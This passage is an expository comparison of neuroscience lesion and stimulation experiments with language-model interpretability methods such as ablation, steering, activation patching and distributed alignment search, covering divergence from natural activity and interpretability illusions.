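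Critics replied that a brain is unlike a chip. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a commentary on the study, asks whether the brain is a computer. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that engineers can describe a chip as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether the brain has such a structure.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the brain differs from the chip in many ways, including its randomness, redundancy and far greater number of connections, and they advise caution about generalising from the chip. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, so the methods' failure there is still a warning. Their argument is persuasive against inferring that a part is specialised for a task because the task needs it. That inference fails whenever tasks share operations, as they surely do in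 brains too. The argument is less persuasive against lesion research in general, because neuroscientists can compare many tasks, measure errors in detail and remove whole areas.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) observe that many interpretability studies of artificial networks find a component that affects behaviour but never specify the operation it performs. Ablation can help locate a component, but finding its causal role takes further experiments.

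### A procedure for removal experiments

Researchers can plan a removal experiment to catch most of these errors:

1. Remove each part alone, then remove parts together if they might be able to replace each other. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. Researchers can start with parts that have similar activity or send signals to the same place, and with parts whose contribution changes after the first ablation.

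2. Vary the timing. In an animal, this means silencing the area at different stages of the task and comparing the effect with that of a permanent lesion, without allowing practice in between. Researchers should also analyse the first trials separately from later ones. In a network, they can ablate a unit at one position in the text instead of throughout, and compare the immediate effect with performance after retraining the remaining parts.

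3. Record downstream activity during and after the removal. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* reports that silencing premotor cortex in mice for 0.6 seconds shifted the time of a lick by about 0.47 seconds. The researchers didn't treat this shift as proof that the area kept time, and recorded its activity as well. They also checked for rebound, a burst of activity after silencing that can trigger a movement by itself. The rebound grew over sessions, so they analysed only the first two days of silencing in this area.

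4. Include controls for the procedure and for general damage. In animals, these include injections of salt water and injections just outside the target. Katz and colleagues also moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons did not cover. The monkeys' performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made them drowsy. In a network, researchers can ablate the same number of randomly chosen units with similar activity, and repeat the test with a different replacement value.

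## Adding or exchanging activity: stimulation, steering and patching

Removing something a system needs usually makes it perform worse, but so do many kinds of unrelated damage. Adding activity allows a more specific prediction. If an animal uses certain neurons to detect rightward motion, activating them should make it report rightward motion more often, even when it is watching something move left. Researchers test artificial networks in a similar way, by adding a chosen pattern to a network's activity or replacing part of that activity with activity the network produced for another input.

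### Microstimulation of area MT

More than 90% of neurons in monkey MT, the area that Katz's team inactivated, respond selectively to a direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak current from one electrode mostly activates neurons with similar preferences. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) used this arrangement to test whether monkeys rely on these neurons to judge motion.

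The monkeys watched a patch of dots. Some of the dots moved together, either in the direction that the neurons near the electrode responded to most strongly or in the opposite direction. The rest appeared at random positions. The monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a 10-microampere current through the electrode while the dots were visible.

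In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report stimulating 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of them it biased choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. The team expressed the size of the effect as the percentage of dots that would have had to join the movement to change the monkey's choices by the same amount. The equivalent was 7.7% of the dots in one experiment and 20.1% in another.

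The current seems to have changed the monkeys' judgement of motion rather than directly affecting their eye movements. The positions of the two lights varied widely between experiments, and no direction of eye movement was consistently paired with a direction of motion. The effect mostly disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. At two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, the neurons preferred opposite directions of motion, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

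Destroying a small part of MT had increased, by a factor of three to eight, the percentage of moving dots that a monkey needed to judge motion, although the monkey recovered within a week. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that this could happen if MT only supplied steady excitation to another area that judges motion, which would make MT permissive in the sense that Otchy's team later used. Lesions could not rule this out, but steady excitation would not explain why the bias produced by stimulation depended on the neurons' preferred direction.

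The researchers chose a display and a task that suited MT neurons, so the experiment does not show that all perception of motion depends on them. They also could not tell which neurons the current activated. Activity may have spread along connections to other neurons with the same preference, in which case the monkeys were responding to a wider circuit.

### Holographic stimulation of chosen neurons

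An electrode would be much less useful in a mouse's visual cortex, where neurons with different preferences are mixed together. Holographic stimulation solves this problem by combining optogenetics with calcium imaging. Researchers record what each neuron responds to, then shape a laser beam into a separate spot for each neuron they want to activate. In the most common version, according to *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*, each spot moves in a spiral over the neuron's cell body.

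*Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* distinguishes two ways of choosing which neurons to activate. Researchers can look for a few neurons that set off a larger group, an effect called pattern completion, or they can activate 10 to 30 neurons that respond during the task.

Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, used pattern completion. Mice learned to lick when they saw one striped pattern, the "Go" stimulus, and not to lick for another, the "No-Go" stimulus. In each mouse, the researchers identified a group of about 14 neurons that reliably became active together in response to the Go stimulus. They measured performance as the percentage of Go trials with licks minus the percentage of No-Go trials with licks.

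In the first experiment, they activated 6 to 13 neurons outside the Go group while the mouse saw the Go stimulus. The share of Go trials on which the Go group responded reliably fell from 88% to 4.3%, and the mouse's performance fell from 81.5% to 66.8%. In the second experiment, they made the task harder by reducing the contrast of the stimuli, and activated pattern-completion neurons, sometimes only two. Performance rose from 58.3% to 82.6%. Activating other members of the Go group did not make the group respond more reliably.

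Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that such groups can be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but the evidence that they are necessary is weak. Performance cannot exceed the percentage of Go trials with a lick, so the mice must still have licked on about two-thirds of Go trials, even though the stimulation had almost abolished the group's normal response. Other neurons, or the group's remaining activity, must have been enough to produce licking on those trials. In the second experiment, performance improved because licking rose by 13.5 percentage points on Go trials and fell by 10.2 points on No-Go trials. Reactivating the Go group does not directly explain the fall on No-Go trials.

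In the third experiment, the mice saw only a grey screen. Stimulating two neurons reactivated the whole Go group on about 5% of trials, and performance on those trials was 70.8%, compared with 18.3% when the group was only partly active. The researchers did not control which trials fell into which category, so a mouse that happened to be more alert might have been more likely both to show the full pattern and to lick. Comparing all stimulated trials with unstimulated ones would avoid this problem. If all the other stimulated trials counted as partial, performance across every stimulated trial would have averaged only about 21%.

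Marshel, Kim and colleagues used the other approach in the same year in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*. They activated about 30 neurons at once, all preferring either vertical or horizontal stripes. In untrained mice, this also activated other neurons, which were more likely to share the group's preference than to have the opposite one. In trained mice, activating either group without any visual stimulus led to the correct response for that orientation. Smaller groups in layer 5 of the cortex worked as well as larger ones in layer 2/3.

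To study how activity spread, Marshel and colleagues had to rule out neurons that the laser had activated by accident. They excluded every neuron they had ever targeted and every neuron close to a target, about 46% of those they recorded. Activity in the remaining neurons resembled the response to real stripes. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes a similar check, in which a decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could classify the activity that stimulation produced.

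### Stimulation that depends on current activity

The third mouse experiment shows why researchers would like to choose trials before they stimulate. Zhang and colleagues did this with their closed-loop system, tested on mice distinguishing rough from smooth sandpaper. A decoder read the activity of texture-sensitive neurons about half a second before the signal to respond. When it predicted a mistake, the system stimulated neurons that preferred the correct texture on half of the trials and left the other half unstimulated. Both sets of trials began from a similar state, so alertness could not easily explain a difference between them. On a third of the trials where the decoder predicted a correct choice, the system instead stimulated neurons that preferred the wrong texture.

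The experiment included seven mice. Several factors could explain why their choices stayed the same even though their neural activity changed. The system could target fewer than 50 neurons in a single thin layer, and signals about the decision are sparse in the part of the brain it covered. Zhang and colleagues also think a simple linear decoder may have captured those signals poorly.

The same system was more clearly successful at controlling single neurons. In a test on four neurons in two mice, it silenced each neuron only when it was highly active. This took an average of 4.2 light pulses per second and suppressed the response to stripes about as well as a fixed rate of 6 pulses per second.

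Faster systems can time stimulation to a movement that is already under way. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* did this in mice that pushed or pulled with a forelimb, stimulating neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, about 2 milliseconds after the force crossed a threshold. The study used a decoder to select one group of neurons associated with pushing and another with pulling, and activated each group during both movements. This design can show whether the same neurons have different effects depending on what the animal is doing.

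### Steering a language model

In an artificial network, researchers can add any pattern they like. Steering adds a vector *v* to the activity *r* while the network runs:

*r*′ = *r* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the difference between two average activities, as in Lampinen's experiments with easy and hard features. If the average is (4, 1) for polite text and (1, 2) for rude text, then *v* = (3, −1), and adding it should make the model's text more polite. Researchers can also take *v* from a linear decoder or a sparse autoencoder, or train it to produce the desired output.

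Steering resembles microstimulation because both push activity in a chosen direction. In both, the researcher must decide how hard to push, and there is no natural choice. A stronger current in MT would have reached neurons with other preferences, which could have cancelled the bias. A small α may have no visible effect on a language model, and a large one can make its text incoherent. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied the value of a feature by as much as 15.

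### Activation patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching doesn't require choosing a strength, because it takes the new activity from another run of the same network. For example, a researcher runs a language model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and saves its activity, then runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and replaces the activity at one layer and one word with the saved version. If the model now answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", the saved activity from that layer and word was enough to change the answer.

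Replacing all the activity at one place transfers everything it contains, including features that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. An interchange intervention transfers only the part that lies along a chosen direction, or within a chosen subspace. The run that supplies the activity is the source, and the run that receives it is the target. For a direction *w* of length one, the new activity is

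*r̂* = *r*ₜ + (*w·r*ₛ − *w·r*ₜ)*w*

where *r*ₜ is the target's activity and *r*ₛ is the source's. Suppose the target is (3, 1), the source is (−2, 0) and the direction is (1, 1)/√2. The calculation has three steps:

1. The target's value along the direction is (3 + 1)/√2 = 4/√2, and the source's is (−2 + 0)/√2 = −2/√2.
2. The difference is −6/√2. Multiplying it by the direction gives (−3, −3).
3. Adding this to the target gives (3, 1) + (−3, −3) = (0, −2).

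The new activity has the source's value along the direction, since (0 − 2)/√2 = −2/√2. It keeps the target's value along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, since (0 + 2)/√2 and (3 − 1)/√2 are both 2/√2. If the network stored the subject's number in the sum of the two units and the verb's tense in their difference, the exchange would replace only the number. Copying the whole source would replace both, and copying only the first unit would give (−2, 1), which matches neither run in number or tense. Even an exchange that changes only the intended direction can produce a state that the network would never reach by itself.

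Nobody can yet make an exchange like this in a brain. It would require lowering the activity of some neurons while raising that of others, and the holographic experiments on visual choices only excited neurons. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, note that keeping stimulation within a circuit's natural patterns generally requires precisely exciting and inhibiting individual neurons within milliseconds.

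### Learning which subspace to exchange

The researcher needs to know which direction to exchange. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from a hypothesis about how the network solves a task. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. The target input is 1, 2, 3 (answer 6), and the source input is 4, 5, 9 (answer 18). If an exchange replaces only the sum of the first two numbers, the network should add the source's 4 + 5 = 9 to the target's 3 and answer 12. If the network instead added the last two numbers first, exchanging that sum would make it add the source's 5 + 9 = 14 to the target's 1 and answer 15.

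These predictions are demanding because neither 12 nor 15 is the correct answer to either input. A method that copied the source's answer would give 18.

Grant and colleagues write the general exchange as

*r̂* = *W*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Wr*ₜ + *DWr*ₛ]

The matrix *W* converts the activity into new coordinates. *D* selects the coordinates that supposedly carry the variable, and *I* − *D* selects the others. The formula takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, then converts the result back into unit activities. In the two-unit example, the rows of *W* are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and *D* selects the first coordinate. The patched coordinates are (−2/√2, 2/√2), which convert back to (0, −2). Patching individual units is the special case in which *W* is the identity matrix.

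DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts *W* to minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c* | *x*, *r̂*)

over *N* pairs of inputs. Here *x* is the target input, *c* is the answer the hypothesis predicts after the exchange, and *p* is the probability the network gives to that answer. A pair adds about 0.01 to the sum if the probability is 0.99 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The researchers then test *W* on new pairs. The share on which the network gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

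A decoder is trained to match a feature's value, but DAS optimises the effect on the output. DAS can therefore ignore a direction that predicts the feature perfectly but lies in the null space. Researchers usually restrict *W* to a linear transformation, partly because a sufficiently flexible map can make rival algorithms fit equally well.

### How the details change the conclusion

Two researchers can patch the same component of the same network and disagree about whether it matters, partly because they exchange activity in different directions. The table below uses the two units from the removal experiments. In a normal run *a* = *b* = 5, and in a run on an altered input *a* = *b* = 0. The researcher exchanges only *a*.

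| Next stage computes | Normal output | Altered output | Normal *a* put into the altered run | Altered *a* put into the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring a part's activity tests whether that part is enough to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether the behaviour continues without it. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how the two tests can give different results. If two parts with activity *a* and *b* produce the output max(*a*, *b*), restoring *a* recovers the whole output, but corrupting it does no damage. The reverse happens with min(*a*, *b*), where restoring *a* has no effect but corrupting it destroys the output.

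In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) systematically studied other choices, including how to alter the input. Researchers can add random noise to the model's representation of some words or replace the words with similar ones. For example, the next word after "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so patching between the two versions isolates the activity that depends on which name is repeated. Adding noise destroys information about the word in general and can push the network into unfamiliar states. The two methods sometimes identified different components as important, and Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible.

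The outcome measure matters too. A language model gives each possible next word a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If only two words are plausible and *d* is the correct word's score minus the other's, the correct word's probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). Patching that raises *d* by 2 can therefore look important or trivial:

| Change in *d* | Change in probability (%) |
|---|---|
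| From −1 to 1 | From 27 to 73 |
| From 4 to 6 | From 98.2 to 99.8 |
| From −5 to −7 | From 0.7 to 0.1 |

Restoring the component in the last row lowers the correct word's score. The score difference changes as much as in the other rows, but the probability was already so low that it could hardly fall further. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss components of this kind and generally recommend using the difference in scores.

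The results also depend on the position patched and the number of layers patched at once. Some researchers restore activity in a window of several neighbouring layers. Zhang and Nanda found that this can produce a much larger peak than the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A plot made with a wide window can therefore make a fact appear to have a well-defined location even when no single layer has much effect.

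### Changing a model to improve it

Some researchers change activity to make a model more useful, for example more truthful or less willing to help with crimes. They need a method that works better than the alternatives on new inputs, with acceptable drawbacks, but it doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known attempt to join the two aims. The researchers added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restored the original activity at one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to the middle layers. The researchers then changed weights in those layers to make the model give a new answer.

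In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the natural assumption that a fact should be edited where tracing finds it. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers of a language model and how well an edit to each layer worked. Tracing gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit to replace one answer with another. They also tried several variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing was related to success in one variant, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

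Tracing may still give the right location despite the mismatch, because it tests something different from editing. Tracing tests whether existing activity at a layer can restore an old answer, while editing tests whether new weights at a layer can impose a different one. An edit to a later layer could override a fact that an earlier layer had retrieved. But the result removes a common argument for tracing, because a successful edit at the traced layer is little evidence that the fact is located there if edits elsewhere work as well or better.

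A simpler alternative to steering is to ask the model for the desired behaviour in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so an answer that mentioned the concept constantly but ignored the instruction would score 0.

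Prompting had the highest average score, at about 0.89. The best method that added a single learned direction, trained for both detection and steering, scored about 0.54. The difference between average activities scored about 0.24, and sparse autoencoder features about 0.17. Directions from linear probes were among the best at detecting concepts in text but among the worst at steering, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept may work poorly for steering.

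Later in 2025, Wu and colleagues reported in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that a new training objective substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Steering trained this way also withstood some attacks that defeated instructions to avoid a concept. This is a practical advantage, since a user's prompt can override an earlier instruction more easily than it can override a change to the model's activity.

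Reliability was still a problem in 2026. Joshi and colleagues write that practitioners often find a probe is highly accurate, but steering along its direction does not reliably change behaviour. The effect can also reverse between conversations, as it did in Gemma. Steering can clearly change what models do, and training has made it more competitive, but a method with a good average score may still fail on a particular prompt.

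These comparisons are relevant to steering as a practical tool, but much less to its use in experiments. A prompt changes activity throughout the network, so it cannot test whether one particular direction affects the answer. A steering method could be the right choice for that test even if it performed worse than prompting on every benchmark.

### Control without understanding

Steering can change a model's output without necessarily showing how the model normally produces it, just as turning a clock's hands changes the time it shows but reveals little about how it keeps time. For example, adding a vector in a late layer that directly raises the score of the word "Rome" will make a model answer "Rome", whether or not the model normally uses that direction to work out where a building is.

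Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a model begins to refuse requests when researchers add a vector, they can conclude that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the vector will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A claim about a particular prompt, such as what would have made the model refuse it, needs evidence about that prompt, not just an average over many prompts.

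A successful intervention is more informative when the prediction is specific. In the MT experiment, researchers predicted which way stimulating each site would bias the monkey, and sites with opposite preferences had opposite effects. In the addition example, the predicted answer is one that neither input would normally produce. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce either result. Showing only that steering makes a behaviour more common is a much weaker test, especially if the researcher tried many layers and strengths and reported the best. Researchers can make the test stricter by fixing the layer and strength in advance, comparing the vector with random ones of the same length, and checking that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

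A failed intervention has just as many explanations. The change may have been too small, made at the wrong layer or made too late. Another part of the system may have supplied the original information, as *b* does when the next stage computes max(*a*, *b*), or later layers may have compensated. In the MT experiment, the current had no significant effect at 32 of the 62 sites, but few researchers would conclude that the neurons there had no role in judging motion.

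A failure to change behaviour is stronger evidence when researchers can show that the intervention did what they intended. Zhang and colleagues had part of this evidence, because their recordings showed that the activity had moved towards the correct choice. They would also need to show that the change reached the areas that control licking, and that naturally occurring changes of similar size could alter the mice's choices. If choices still did not change, it would be much harder to argue that the mice were using the activity that the decoder had read.

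## Checking that the altered activity is a state the system could reach

Swapping activity between two runs of a network combines patterns that may never occur together. Researchers usually assume that the system could have reached the resulting state by itself. If it couldn't, its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant and colleagues note that much research on artificial networks depends on this assumption, but that researchers often leave it untested. A system's natural distribution is the set of activity patterns it produces without intervention. Divergence is the departure of altered activity from that distribution.

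### How an exchange can leave the natural distribution

Suppose the natural activity of two units fills a disc of radius 5 centred on (0, 0). The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) both lie on its edge. If a researcher combines the first unit's activity from (5, 0) with the second unit's activity from (0, 5), the result is (5, 5), which is outside the disc because it is about 7.1 from the centre.

Grant and colleagues prove that, for any disc, exchanging one coordinate between two points inside it can produce a point outside it. Let the centre be *c*, the source *c* + *u* and the target *c* + *v*, where neither *u* nor *v* is longer than the radius *r*. After the exchange, the activity is *c* + (*u*₁, *v*₂), which lies √(*u*₁² + *v*₂²) from the centre. If *u* = (*r*, 0) and *v* = (0, *r*), this distance is *r*√2, which is greater than the radius. Many exchanges stay inside the disc, such as those between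 (1, 2) and (2, 1), but a researcher who tried every pair would eventually produce activity outside it.

The same is true of almost every other shape. Exchanges are certain to stay inside the region only if each unit can take any of its usual values whatever the other units are doing. If the region has no holes or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the units' axes. When two units tend to rise and fall together, their activity forms a tilted cloud, and exchanging one unit's value between states at opposite ends of the cloud produces states in the empty corners. DAS avoids the problem only if the activity happens to form a box in the coordinates it learns.

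Grant and colleagues also looked for divergence in language models. In Llama 3 8B, they shifted activity by the difference between two averages and, in a separate test, replaced it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. In another Llama-based model, they used a version of DAS to exchange activity. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. For example, if the natural values are 0 and 2 and the altered values are 1 and 3, the distance is 1. With all three methods, altered activity was further from natural activity than natural samples were from each other. This shows that divergence is common, but not that the conclusions of such experiments are wrong.

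### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence does not undermine a claim about a computation if it does not affect that computation. This is true of any divergence within the null space and of some divergence outside it. Suppose two units normally have activities of (4, 4) or (1, 1), and later stages respond only to whether the second unit's activity is positive. An exchange that produces (4, 1) creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but it has the same effect as (4, 4).

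Pernicious divergence changes the behaviour through a route that the network doesn't normally use, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, four units with activities *h*₁ to *h*₄ feed three units in the next layer. Those three units compute the following sums and turn negative results into zero:

- 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- *h*₂ − 0.5
- *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

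The network answers A if the three results add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. A researcher tries to change the answer from B to A by adding (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the difference between the average activities for the two answers.

| Input | Activity | Next layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| Second A input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
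| First B input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Second B input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| First B input, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| Second B input, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

The intervention succeeds both times. But for the first B input, the new answer depends entirely on the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input.

A hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in some contexts. They extend the example so that the third unit and a context signal both support another answer, C. When the context signal is 0, the altered first B input still gives A. When the signal is 0.9, the altered input gives C, although natural A inputs still give A. A researcher who tested only with the signal at 0 would miss the change.

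Whether divergence matters depends on the claim. Two changes that cancel out in a weighted sum don't affect a claim about the sum, but they could mislead a researcher studying one of the connections that feed it.

### An exchange that works through a silent unit

An interchange intervention can have the predicted effect even when the chosen direction has no role in the normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units have activities (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is *h*₃ + 2*h*₂. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third appears to pass *x* on.

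Suppose a researcher exchanges activity along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a source input of 1 and a target input of −1:

1. The source activity is (1, 0, 1), with a value of 1/√2 along the direction. The target activity is (−1, 0, −1), with a value of −1/√2.
2. The difference is 2/√2. Multiplying it by the direction gives (1, 1, 0).
3. Adding this to the target gives (0, 1, −1), and the output is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

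An output of 1 is what the researcher would predict if the direction carried *x*, but the third unit still has an activity of −1. The exchange used a difference in the first unit, which affects nothing, to activate the second, which is normally silent. Exchanging either of these units alone would have left the output at −1. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second's dormant, and describe the result as an interpretability illusion.

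Transformers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's MLP, the part that follows attention, has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 weighted sums of their activity. At least 2,304 dimensions of that activity therefore lie in the null space.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the task in which a sentence about John and Mary should end with the name that appears only once. They used DAS to look for a direction that carried the order of the names, first in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, then in the residual stream, the running total of what the layers so far have added. To check for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that lay in the null space and repeated the exchange. They measured how far the correct name's lead over the other name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name led on average, as the hypothesis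 predicted.

| Activity exchanged | Fall in the correct name's lead (%) | Answers that changed to the other name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Exchanging the entire MLP activation slightly increased the correct name's lead, but exchanging a single direction within it nearly halved that lead. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of this effect, even though exchanging that part alone did nothing. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when its null-space part was removed, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of name order.

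They suggest the same mechanism explains why Hase's team could edit a fact in layers where causal tracing had not located it. An edit can activate a dormant direction in a layer even if that layer doesn't normally store the fact.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because the copying network can be described in more than one way. Its output, *h*₃ + 2*h*₂, equals *h*₃ + (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂), which for natural activity is *x* + *x* − *x*. The network then holds three copies of *x*. It adds two of them, the third unit and the supposedly illusory direction, and replacing either one changes the output to the source's value. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the two is artificial in this network, but argue that it is real in GPT-2,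 where a similar redescription would have to mix activity from different components. They also expect such directions to exist in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a model, and find it implausible that all of these MLPs represent the feature.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space check can reject a genuine direction. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a target of 1 and a source of 5, exchanging the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but they calculate that using the remainder changes it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

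This calculation leaves the remainder with a length below one. Rescaled to length one, the remainder is (0, 2, 1)/√5 and adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the target. The output is then 5, so nothing is lost, although according to the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger. The illusory direction has the same rescaled remainder, so it would also pass the check. With only one output, this network is too small to show whether the check works.

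The broader and stronger point behind the calculation is that natural activity varies along directions that lie partly in the null space, because nothing in ordinary training prevents this. A direction that captures natural variation will therefore often have a null-space part, which is not evidence of an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They read the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and DAS has reached about 85% in some of their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such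 a direction may only return the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues would expect it to fail on other facts.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. Wu's team repeated the search and got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so both groups locate name order in the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

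### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding such pathways to GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" in sentences about people such as kings and queens.

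Each planted unit measures activity along one direction and responds only above a threshold, which Liu and Chen set just beyond the highest value for any prompt in the experiment. If the highest natural value is 3 and the threshold is 3.2, the unit is inactive for every prompt, but an intervention that pushes the value to 4 gives it an activity of 0.8. The unit's output then favours one of the answers. In some versions, the output goes through new units or pushes one or 64 existing units outside their usual ranges. In the hardest version, Liu and Chen spread the output over 128 existing units and keep each within its usual range, so only the combination is unnatural.

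Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions. After each success, they switched off the planted units. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They then scored several tests by how often each ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where chance is 0.5:

| Test | Some units outside their usual range | All units within their usual range |
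|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activity | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later units to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards similar natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activity was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from false ones, because the false ones tended to be closer to natural activity. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in activity alter the decision, while a genuine change of answer often requires a larger change in activity. Distance also can't distinguish departures that affect later layers from those that don't.

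The clamping test measures how much the decision after an intervention depends on unusual activity in later MLP units. The researchers first record each unit's range in natural runs that end with the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while keeping each unit within its range, layer by layer. The score is the fall in the chosen answer's lead, divided by a typical natural lead. Suppose a typical lead is 4, the intervention produces a lead of 3, and clamping turns it into −1. The score is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so the decision depended heavily on unusual activity. If clamping changes nothing, the score is 0.

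Clamping single units cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as the point (5, 5) outside the disc. Moving the later activity towards similar natural activity first can help. This raised scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen's choice between "is" and "are". But it scored 0.48 for Qwen's choice of pronoun, where no test worked reliably. Liu and Chen consider the problem unsolved.

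DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways because it searches for any direction that produces the predicted answer. When the pathways pushed units outside their usual ranges, they supplied most of the predicted answer's lead in 81–100% of DAS's successes on pronouns. On "is" and "are", that share of successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Because the pathways were planted, these figures don't measure how often models normally contain such easy shortcuts.

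In the original models, clamping removed more than a typical lead in at most 0.8% of successes for ordinary patching, mean differences and DAS. Liu and Chen then made DAS search outside the leading principal components and the direction it had originally found. In Pythia 6.9B, with one component excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times and none of the successes looked suspicious, so the genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions. In Qwen, however, about 30% of the successes on "is" and "are" depended on later units being outside their usual ranges when the researchers excluded one or four components. These successes may have used the wrong mechanism, but nobody can confirm this without planted pathways.

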